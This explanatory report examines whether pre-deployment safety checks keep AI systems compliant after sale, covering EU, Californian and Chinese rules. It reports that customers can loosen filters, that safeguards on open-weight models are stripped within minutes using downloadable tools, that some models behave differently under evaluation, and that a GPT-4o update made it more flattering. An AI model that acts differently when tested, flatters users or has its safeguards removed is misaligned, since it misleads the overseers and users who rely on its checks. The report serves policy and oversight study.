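# Do safety checks before deployment keep AI systems compliant after sale?

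## What does a safety check before deployment verify?

A pre-deployment check is one that an AI system must pass before anyone sells it, licenses it, opens access to it or switches it on. Some laws, purchase contracts and access programmes require such checks. The checkers may work for the company that built the system, an independent auditor or a public authority. They read documentation, run tests and look at settings, then approve or reject the system. Most of these systems contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. The safeguards are whatever keeps that model from giving dangerous answers or taking unauthorised actions.

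A safety check before deployment verifies the state of a system at one time. Whether the approval still holds months later depends on who can change the system and what someone checks again.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". It proposes that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, similarly gives evidence a validity period and has reviewers return to it when the period ends or a declared dependency changes, whichever comes first. Neither work measures how fast real findings become outdated, so "days or weeks" is an expert judgement. The rule about dependencies is the more useful part, because checkers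 must write down what their finding depends on.

### An invented hospital

An invented example helps distinguish the possible changes. A hospital group buys a drug-information assistant so that pharmacists and nurses can ask it about doses and interactions. The group is the customer, the organisation that buys or licenses the system and uses it (EU law says "deployer"). The company that sells the assistant is the supplier, meaning whoever develops a system or puts it on the market (EU law says "provider"). Staff normally use the assistant through the supplier's servers, but the licence also lets the group keep a local copy for sites with poor connections.

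On day 0 the assistant passes its check. On day 40 an administrator switches off a filter that keeps blocking pharmacists' questions about overdoses. On day 90 the supplier replaces the underlying model with a newer one. On day 120 the hospital's engineers retrain the local copy on the group's prescribing guidelines. By day 121 the hospital has two assistants, both different from the one that passed the check. All three changes are ordinary administration, and nobody means any harm.

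### The safety configuration and who can change it

The safety configuration is the set of parts on which a safety finding depends. It has six:

- the model version, meaning one particular set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour
- trained refusals, the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, which sits inside the weights
- filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers
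- fixed instructions, often called a system prompt, which the software places before every user's request
- permissions, which settle what tools, files and networks the system can reach
- human approval steps, the points at which a person must confirm before the system goes on

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) has a compact notation for part of this. A user sends a request $u$, the software adds fixed instructions $s$, and a model $f$ with weights $\theta$ produces a response:

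$$r = f_{\theta}(s, u)$$

A filter then scores the pair $(u, r)$ and substitutes a refusal if the score passes a threshold. Editing $s$ or moving the threshold does not change $\theta$, but the paper treats each combination of instructions and filter as a separate configuration, with its own failure rates on requests for malware and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). A test result therefore applies to the model with those instructions and that filter, not to the model alone.

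The list of six is not exhaustive, and what else belongs on it depends on the finding. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes data refreshes, retraining, new tools and new versions of the software around the model among the changes that can invalidate older evidence. If the day-0 finding was that the hospital's assistant gives correct maximum doses, the drug database it consults belongs on the list too.

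Who can change these parts depends on how the supplier delivers the system. Under hosted access, the model runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's servers, and the customer sends it requests. In a customer-run deployment, the model runs on machines that the customer controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. These categories overlap, since a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers also has a customer-run deployment. The middle column of the table applies when the weights are not public.

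| Part | Hosted access | Customer-run deployment | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Supplier or cloud host; the customer can at most delay a replacement | Customer, who decides whether to install what the supplier issues | Anyone with a copy |
| Trained refusals | Supplier; the customer too, where the supplier offers retraining | Customer, if its staff can reach the weights | Anyone with a copy |
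| Filters | Supplier; the customer within limits that the supplier sets | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Fixed instructions | Supplier for the core rules, customer for its own additions | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Permissions | Customer for the tools and data it connects, supplier for the rest | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Human approval steps | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs the copy |

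Customers with hosted access can still weaken some safeguards themselves. On Microsoft's cloud, filters sort content into four categories of harm (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) and four levels of severity, and by default they block anything at medium severity or above. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can loosen that threshold so that the filters block only high-severity content, but turning a harm filter off requires Microsoft's approval. The shield against jailbreaks is on by default, and any customer can turn it off without approval. The hospital's change on day 40 would therefore take only a menu setting. A programmer can also attach a different filter configuration to a single request, which overrides the deployment's setting for that request, so an inspector who read only the deployment's settings would miss the change.

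*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, describes a "chain of command" for fixed instructions, in which the developer's core rules stand above the instructions that a deploying organisation adds. The core rules supposedly "cannot be overridden by developers or users". Developers intend this order of precedence, but it does not guarantee that the rules will hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, finds that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high, though falling, rate.

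The customer has the least control over the model version. Microsoft generally retires a model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. When it retired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1. A customer can refuse automatic upgrades, but then the deployment stops working on the retirement date. The hospital in the example could therefore lose the configuration that passed the check even if it made no mistakes.

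Microsoft notifies customers at least 60 days before it retires a model. It also promises at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and advises customers to test their applications on it. That leaves time for re-verification, which means repeating all or part of the original check after deployment. But a hosted system can change without a new version number. InfoQ (2026) looked at an update to Microsoft's model router, a service that picks a model for each request. Customers on default settings gained two models they had never evaluated, and may have lost four they had been using, without deploying anything new themselves. Customers who had restricted the router to a chosen subset did not get the new models.

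Customers can sometimes change a model's trained refusals, even though these are stored in the weights. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own data; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it without the supplier's help and undo the safety training. The developer cannot recall the copies or guarantee that users will adopt a fix, whereas the host of a closed model can roll one out to everyone.

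### Documents, behaviour and identity

Checkers can examine three different objects, and a certificate does not always make clear which of them they examined.

Documents used in a safety check include technical descriptions, risk assessments, instructions for use, and records of who approves what. They are a large part of the EU's conformity assessment. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that this assessment covers risk management, logging and human oversight as well as accuracy and robustness. Documents can describe parts of the configuration that no test of the model can check, such as whether a pharmacist has to sign off a recommendation. Their weakness is that the company under examination usually writes them. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor has to take on trust. An auditor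 could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

Behaviour under test is what the system does when testers send it requests. They might ask the hospital's assistant for lethal doses under a dozen pretexts and count the refusals. This is the most direct evidence of safety, but testers can try only some of the inputs that users will later try. The system may also behave differently under test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Even a flawless result applies only to the configuration that was tested.

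Identity is the narrower question of whether the software is still the same. The usual way to check a file is with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents and that changes when the file changes. If the hospital's engineers hash the weights on day 0 and again after the retraining on day 120, the two values will differ. The engineers cannot tell from the hashes whether the change did damage, because a harmful retraining and a harmless conversion to a different file format both produce a new value.

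*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) shows why identity matters to the other two kinds of evidence. The statement "this system has property P" means both that somebody evaluated a configuration and found P, and that people who use the system under the same name, later or elsewhere, get that configuration. If only the second claim is false, the evaluators have a correct result about a system that nobody can locate any more.

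With hosted access this happens easily, because the customer has a model name but no file to hash. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the supplier's own labels could serve instead of a hash. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they sent one fixed prompt, from one account, to six OpenAI model names and recorded the identifier that OpenAI returned for the configuration behind each response. Across 69,600 responses, the number of different identifiers per name ranged from 37, for a dated version that OpenAI presents as fixed, to 223. No identifier accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's responses.

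The experiment shows that an outsider cannot use the identifier to confirm that a system is the one that passed the check. It does not show that the safeguards changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the identifier covers, and a change of hardware might alter it while every safeguard stays in place. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is better evidence that behaviour can change under an unchanged name. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that the update made the model markedly more flattering. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the label remained GPT-4o throughout.

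Detecting each change at the hospital takes a different check. When the administrator switched off the filter on day 40, the documents and the hash of the weights did not change, so someone has to read the current settings or repeat the relevant tests. Hospital staff can learn about the new model of day 90 from the supplier's notices, if they read them, but only new tests show how it behaves. Comparing hashes of the weights immediately reveals the retraining of day 120, but the person who computes the hash must be willing to report the result.

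### Prevent, detect, penalise

People who say that a check "enforces" safety may mean that it prevents, detects or penalises changes to a system. Preventing a change means making it impossible, or at least requiring someone's permission first, as Microsoft does when a customer wants a harm filter turned off. Detecting a change means finding out that it has happened, for instance by comparing today's settings with those on record. Penalising a change means imposing a consequence, such as a fine, damages under the contract or the end of the service. A change must be detected before anyone can penalise it, and detection achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on it.

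The supplier could have prevented the hospital's change on day 40 by not offering the switch. It could also have detected the change, because the setting is stored on servers that the supplier or its cloud host controls. It could have penalized the hospital only if their contract forbade the change. On day 90 the supplier makes the change, and the hospital might want to stop it. If the supplier's terms resemble Microsoft's, the hospital can delay the change only until the retirement date.

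By day 120 the work is taking place on the hospital's own machines. The supplier can't see it without a technical means of monitoring those machines, such as remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware provides a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Otherwise the supplier can only rely on the contract and hope that someone mentions the retraining. If the model had been open-weight, there might have been only a licence and no contract. Websites that distribute models can take down altered versions, but they can't remove the copies people already have.

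A pre-deployment check prevents only the release of a system that fails on day 0. After that, it is useful for the record it leaves. If the certificate gives only the product's name, an inspector who arrives on day 121 has nothing to compare the assistant with. With a record of the model version, the filter thresholds, the text of the fixed instructions, the connected tools and the names of the people who must approve an action, the inspector can examine each difference and decide which parts of the original check to run again.

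## What do laws require before an AI system is sold, and what afterwards?

If the hospital's assistant counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the inspector who arrives on day 121 would have a record to compare it with. Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier must document its design, testing and any planned changes, and must keep that documentation for ten years. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no supplier has yet had to pass the pre-sale check.

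A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, and it makes a good test case because a customer can alter it in many ordinary ways.

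### Who does the checking

Under Article 43, the supplier carries out the pre-sale assessment itself for nearly every purpose in Annex III, including recruitment. Its staff review the quality management system and the documentation, and decide whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. For biometric systems, the supplier may do this only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of complying with its law. Otherwise, the assessment must be done by a notified body, an independent assessment organisation that a member state has designated.

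AI in regulated products goes through the product's own assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that including AI does not by itself require an outside assessment. A manufacturer allowed to assess its own product under the product law can still do so if it has applied standards covering all the AI requirements.

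A supplier that finds its system compliant signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles and has no expiry date. Suppliers of Annex III systems also register those systems in an EU database.

A notified body's certificate expires after at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product, and the supplier can renew it only through a re-assessment. Under the Act's procedure for notified bodies, the supplier must also report any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is due. Notified bodies also audit the supplier's quality management periodically, and the amended Article 43 applies the rules on those audits to AI in regulated products. A supplier of recruitment software has no certificate to renew and no notified body to report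 to, so until an authority looks into the matter, the supplier alone judges whether a change calls for a new assessment.

### Which changes reopen the assessment

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system must put it through a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Even a large change is therefore exempt if the supplier planned for it in the first assessment.

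Under Article 43(4)'s exemption for systems that keep learning after sale, a change is not substantial if the supplier determined in advance how the system and its performance would change, and documented this. Medical device regulators approve planned changes in a similar way. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant while they happen. This is a reasonable safeguard when an outsider reads the description, but for recruitment software, the vendor decides whether its own description is detailed enough.

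The range of uses and settings a supplier assesses before the sale thus determines how freely it can change the system later. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators and companies, calls this a strategic choice. A supplier that assesses its software only for shop assistant jobs and one group of settings will soon need a new assessment. Covering all jobs and a wide range of settings takes more testing at the start, but the supplier won't need a new assessment so soon.

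The new assessment need not repeat every test. The AI Act borrows the idea of a substantial modification from older EU product law, and CERRE cites the Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law, which lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. The *Blue Guide* also treats software updates as maintenance if the product still complies afterwards. This guidance weakens the complaint that a strict reading would make every update ruinously expensive. It helps less with a retrained model, because the model's behaviour may have changed in ways that nobody intended, and someone has to test each aspect to know whether it was affected.

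### The retailer that moves a slider

CERRE gives a hypothetical example in which a retailer buys software that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses the software to judge existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this a likely substantial modification because the purpose, data and functions have all changed.

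The paper then considers the changes separately. In one variant, the retailer applies the software to every job it advertises, with no new data or functions. In another, it periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift the scores of some demographic groups. In a further variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. CERRE is much less certain about these variants and does not definitively classify any of them. Much depends on what the vendor's first assessment covered.

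In the most instructive variant, the retailer changes only the settings. It uses the vendor's configuration page to give some criteria more weight and lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews, even though the code and training data stay the same.

Suppose the vendor tested for bias with years of uninterrupted work counting for between 10% and 30% of the score, and the retailer sets it to 60%. Applicants who took time out to raise children now rank lower. On one reading, this is an unplanned change that affects compliance, so the retailer has made a substantial modification. On another, the vendor offered 60% as an option and must have foreseen that somebody would choose it, so the fault lies in the first assessment. It is not clear from the Act's definition which reading is correct. Either way, the person who changed the setting saw an ordinary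 settings page and had no particular reason to get legal advice.

A change to one AI system can also make another, unmodified system perform worse. In CERRE's second case, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The risk system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it is probably exempt. But the alarm system's vendor validated its thresholds against the old scores, and its alarms may now come too late or too often. The alarm vendor has no modification to declare, and may not even know about the update.

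### Who carries the duties after a change

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25. The retailer must then write the documentation, carry out the assessment, attach the CE mark, register the system and monitor it, as the vendor did before the sale. Under the amended Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the retailer by handing over sufficient documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The European Union's amending regulation also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

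This arrangement puts responsibility on the party that made the change, which seems fair. But it also discourages that party from calling the change substantial, and few personnel departments will do so voluntarily. A retailer takes on all of a supplier's duties if it decides that its new weights are a substantial modification, whereas if it calls them routine it takes on none and is penalised only if an authority later disagrees.

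The vendor may not find out about the change either. CERRE finds no apparent duty on someone who modifies a system to notify the original supplier. A retailer that accepts its new role must register the system in the EU database, but there will be no such entry if the retailer misjudged the change or didn't realise it had to assess it.

Other provisions can reveal such a change. Article 26 obliges customers to follow the supplier's instructions for use, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and pass relevant findings to the supplier. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authority. A supplier can use the duty to follow instructions to restrict changes. If its instructions limit the weight of uninterrupted work to 30%, a retailer that chooses 60% is in breach, whether or not the change was substantial.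 Better still, the supplier could build the limit into the page.

The Act's logging requirement is the closest it comes to automatic detection. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and customers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not list the events, but a change to a system's weights or thresholds is an obvious candidate. A log of such changes would let an inspector reconstruct what the retailer did, but it would not alert anyone at the time unless someone had set up alerts.

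Article 72 requires the supplier to carry out continuing post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence on how a system performs after sale and using it to judge whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the monitoring plan must cover interactions with other AI systems. The hospital's alarm vendor would need that coverage. A vendor that hosts the recruitment software can read the retailer's settings, as in the hospital example. Otherwise, the vendor depends on what the retailer sends or on reporting it built into the software.

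The original Act allowed the Commission to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union removed that power in July 2026 to give suppliers more flexibility, and instructed the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A vendor could therefore design a plan around complaints and average accuracy without ever checking customers' settings. The authorities would have to decide whether such a plan satisfies Article 72.

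CERRE asks whether suppliers should have to watch for modifications at all, arguing that a supplier with many customers on a hosted service may find it difficult or even impossible to monitor every use. That is plausible for uses such as someone in a customer's personnel department starting to compare job candidates using a general chatbot, but much less plausible for settings stored on the supplier's own servers. CERRE acknowledges support or input for the series in which the paper appeared from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, the kind of companies that would have to do the monitoring. It states that they bear no responsibility for the paper's content.

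### What the authorities can do

National market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk rules. They can demand documents and data, inspect premises and, under stricter conditions, examine source code. They can also order a system to be corrected, withdrawn or recalled. Suppliers must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These powers are strong, but the Act does not schedule regular inspections of self-assessed systems, so authorities will usually use them in response to an incident or a complaint, or when they decide to investigate a whole sector.

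The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some systems. The amended Article 75 gives it sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter premises, seal records, appoint outside experts, and order a company to give access to its systems and explain them. It can enforce its orders with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also make a company's promises binding, and reopen the case if the facts behind the decision change materially.

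The European Union limited the AI Office's authority over customers to those that are also the supplier or belong to the supplier's group of companies. If a retailer weakens the safeguards of a chatbot from a large AI developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the retailer. A national authority that suspects the developer can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has four months to reply whether it will act. If the developer and customer caused a change together, for example because the customer further loosened a loose default setting, the two supervisors would therefore need to talk to each other.

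### General-purpose systems have no assessed starting point

These rules all compare a system with its first assessment, which general-purpose systems usually don't have. CERRE describes a company that licenses a chat assistant for all its staff. The supplier never offered the assistant as a high-risk system, so nobody assessed it for recruitment. If the company then uses it to build a tool that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), because it has changed the assistant's purpose.

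But the company might build nothing. Its personnel staff might simply start using the assistant to summarise CVs, and some might ask it to compare candidates systematically, without anyone deciding to deploy a recruitment system. CERRE considers it unclear whether this use makes the company a provider. A low threshold would make many employers providers of high-risk AI because of what their staff paste into a chat window, while a high one would let staff do the same ranking manually in a general tool without any assessment.

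Agents make the problem harder. Suppose the supplier enables the assistant to plan and use outside tools, and the customer connects the assistant to its internal systems. The assistant might then carry out steps of a recruitment process as part of a larger task, even though no one at the company chose that purpose. Article 25(1)(c) refers to someone who modifies the purpose, and here it is hard to identify that person. CERRE asks the AI Office to address this in guidance but does not propose a rule.

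Suppliers also try out new versions on live users through A/B tests, in which they route a random share of requests to the new version and compare the results. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE thinks an A/B test inside an existing service could count as either exempt research or real-world testing. If it counts as research, the recruitment software might screen some applicants with a version that nobody has assessed yet. The Act has a separate route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which requires a plan, registration and informed consent, but it has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

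General-purpose AI models come under different rules, which have applied since August 2025. Suppliers must document their models, and suppliers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A supplier can release a model without a conformity assessment or CE mark and answer regulators' questions afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. It can request information, evaluate a model, and require the supplier to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the duties continue after release, the AI Office can examine the version currently in use.

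These powers apply to the model's supplier. A customer who retrains the model takes on a supplier's duties only if the change is significant enough. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company that weakened a large model's refusals by briefly retraining it on company documents would stay far below that threshold. The amount of computing power used is a poor guide to how retraining affected the safeguards.

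### The dates, and guidelines still to come

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
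| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the purposes in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, however old they are |

Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a vendor sells one licence for its recruitment software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same software to new customers for years without any assessment. Such a system gets its first assessment only if someone recognises that its design has changed significantly. Vendors therefore have an incentive to launch before the rules begin and to describe later updates as minor. A customer's new settings hardly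 count as a change of design.

Everyone involved would benefit from examples of what counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026 CERRE still described the AI Office's guidelines on the subject as forthcoming. The Commission had published draft guidelines on a separate question, which systems are high-risk. The July regulation sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product laws, but adds no deadline for the guidelines on substantial modification.

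CERRE recommends that the guidelines list the kinds of change that can affect compliance. Its proposed list includes retraining the model, revising the system prompt, connecting new tools, replacing filters or adjusting their thresholds, and changing how humans oversee the system. These changes cover nearly everything in the safety configuration from the hospital example. If the AI Office adopted the list, the administrator who switched off a filter on day 40 could check it to see whether that change can affect compliance.

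CERRE also warns against reading "substantial modification" broadly, because suppliers who feared a new assessment might delay improvements, including safety improvements. It would generally leave routine updates outside the regime. It suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it would weigh the extra burden first. Such a review would catch a vendor that lowers a threshold slightly every month. It would also provide a regular occasion to compare a self-assessed system with the version that was assessed, which otherwise happens only if somebody notices a change.

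### California's licence clause

California's AI Transparency Act requires no assessment before sale. It uses the licence to deal directly with a customer who removes a safeguard. The safeguard is a latent disclosure, a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio that identifies the supplier, the system and the time of creation. It protects against deception rather than dangerous answers. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that an amending act, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September 2026 and removed the threshold of a million monthly users. The law now covers small suppliers as well as large ones.

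The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires a supplier that licenses its system to bind the licensee by contract to keep the system's ability to include the mark. If the supplier "knows" that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer do this, the supplier must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change. The licensee must then stop using the system.

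The trigger is more concrete than the EU's definition because it depends on whether the system can still mark its output, not on whether a change was foreseen. The consequence is also automatic. But the clause does not require suppliers to check their licensees' systems. The 96 hours run from discovery, so a supplier that never tests its licensees' output may never have to revoke a license. A court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though the clause does not provide for that.

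The penalties do not improve suppliers' incentive to look for removals. The National Law Review reports a civil penalty for suppliers of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. A supplier that discovers a removal and then misses the deadline by 30 days would owe $150,000 if the authorities treat the delay as one continuing violation. If the supplier never discovers the removal, it owes nothing under this clause and keeps a paying customer.

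SB 1000 may have changed the clause. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an early version would have shortened the 96 hours to 48. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood on 9 June. That version set the limit at 72 hours, applied it only to licensees whom the supplier can identify, and released suppliers from any duty to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire" into what licensees do with the system. The legislature could still amend the bill before the governor signed it, and the National Law Review's summary of the signed act does not mention licensees. The limit in force today may therefore be 72 hours, 96 hours or something else. Neither the original clause nor the June version requires suppliers to check what licensees do with the system.

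The same clause covers suppliers that host their systems and suppliers whose software runs on a licensee's own machines. The clause is lenient for suppliers that host, since many of them could sample the output and check for the mark. It makes more sense for the others, because checking would require access that the licensee may not want to give.

Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because their supplier may not know who uses them. The California Legislature's 2025 amendment to the *California AI Transparency Act*, AB 853, addresses this by regulating websites that offer AI systems for download. From 1 January 2027, these websites may not knowingly offer a system that does not place the required disclosures. A website might then remove an altered system once someone reports it, but it could not remove the copies people already have. The rule again exempts websites that have not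 checked, because it applies only to those that act "knowingly".

### China's registration and what follows it

China requires a check before launch and imposes more continuing duties alongside it. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies, apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to models a company uses only internally. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include public chatbots, need a security assessment and registration with the authorities.

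Much of the assessment tests the model's behaviour. Under a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260-003, 2024), which later became the basis of a national standard, companies must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. Acceptable answers must be politically acceptable as well as free of discrimination and privacy violations, so although the mechanism is comparable, a Chinese registration certifies something rather different from what a European or American reader would call safety.

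After registration, a company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. The authorities may inspect the service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Separate rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) give the company ten working days to update its registered details if they change. Under the technical document, a company should also repeat its own security assessment after an important update to the model. The company decides which updates are important, as in the EU.

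Some of China's triggers for a new assessment do not depend on deciding whether a model has changed substantially. Rules from 2018 on online services that can influence opinion require a new assessment when the number of users rises markedly, when the spread of harmful content shows that existing safeguards are not working, or when an authority demands one in writing. The number of users is easier to establish than a substantial change to a model, and an authority that suspects a problem can order an assessment without first showing that anyone modified the system. The EU's definition of substantial modification includes no such triggers, although EU authorities can investigate a suspected risk.

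The rules fit hosted services best, because the company that registered the model also runs it. Under an April 2024 notice, a customer who builds an app on a registered model must display the model's name and registration number. Users can identify the registered model from this number, but not which version the app runs or which instructions and filters the app's maker has added.

There is little evidence of enforcement against registered services. In June 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration reported that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. Chinese authorities therefore do act against products already in use, but the total does not separate services that had never registered from registered ones whose safeguards had weakened since their assessment.

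## How often are safeguards changed after release, and by whom?

Nobody appears to have measured, in China or elsewhere, what share of checked commercial AI systems later lose a safeguard or run with a weaker one. Measuring this would require a list of the systems that passed, a record of each one's safety configuration when it passed, and permission to inspect the systems again. In the EU, no such list can exist until the high-risk rules take effect.

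People have counted what is easy to see: altered models on public websites, settings in one supplier's product, and instructions in public code. These counts show that changing safeguards is common, and routine among some groups, but they don't reliably show what any particular hospital or retailer does.

### People who download open-weight models

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a tool that anyone can download and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of their report. The tool's developer told the journalists that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. This is his own claim, but it is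 believable given how quickly the journalists altered Llama 3.3.

Changing a model's safeguards used to require an expert. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News, quotes the head of Alice, an AI security company, who says it now takes a laptop that costs about $400.

If the developer is right about Gemma 4, a check that relied on the model's trained refusals was no longer accurate for at least one copy within an hour and a half of release. A check on what a model can do without its refusals would stay accurate for longer. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses the capabilities of its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

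The tool's developer also claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), an independent census of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, gives some idea of whether the first number is plausible. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, by any method, and 8,164 repackaged copies in formats that run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

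The tool accounted for roughly half of those later models, or about 800 by early March. That is far below the developer's figure of 3,500, but he gave it about two months later and may have counted repackaged copies. 10a Labs also could not identify the tool behind every model. The census itself is uncertain because a single AI model sorted the 17,727 candidate pages, and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

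WXXI News reports a higher figure for a narrower category, with over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one particular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The current total probably includes repackaged copies.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest count but uses the loosest definition. It maps how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derive from one another and classes 11,598 of them as lacking safeguards. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 of these and confirmed that all of them lacked safeguards. But the category includes models that never had safeguards. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is one of them, so its 19 million downloads are not evidence that anyone removed safeguards.

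Downloads are a bad measure of use. One person may download a model ten times, and a company's servers may download it again at every restart, while a copy shared offline among several people counts once. Altered models run on the user's own computer without an internet connection, so the original developer cannot see who uses them or what for.

Altered models are a small share of those on Hugging Face. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 1.6 million models there, and the originals and copies in 10a Labs' census total less than 1% of that. The low percentage is not very reassuring, though, because a person who wants a model without safeguards needs to find only one.

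Taking down an altered model is hard because copies of it often remain. Each original in 10a Labs' census has 2.4 repackaged copies on average, and Lin and colleagues traced a third of their models to five other platforms. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a website could achieve more by acting against those accounts than by pursuing the thousand or more people who make originals. One of the three accounts and its 936 copies have disappeared from Hugging Face since the census, but 10a Labs reports that other people's copies of that account's work remain.

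10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects built on models without safeguards, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 by late 2025. The rise began before the ten-minute tool existed, around the time ready-packaged models became easy to install, so convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of altered models.

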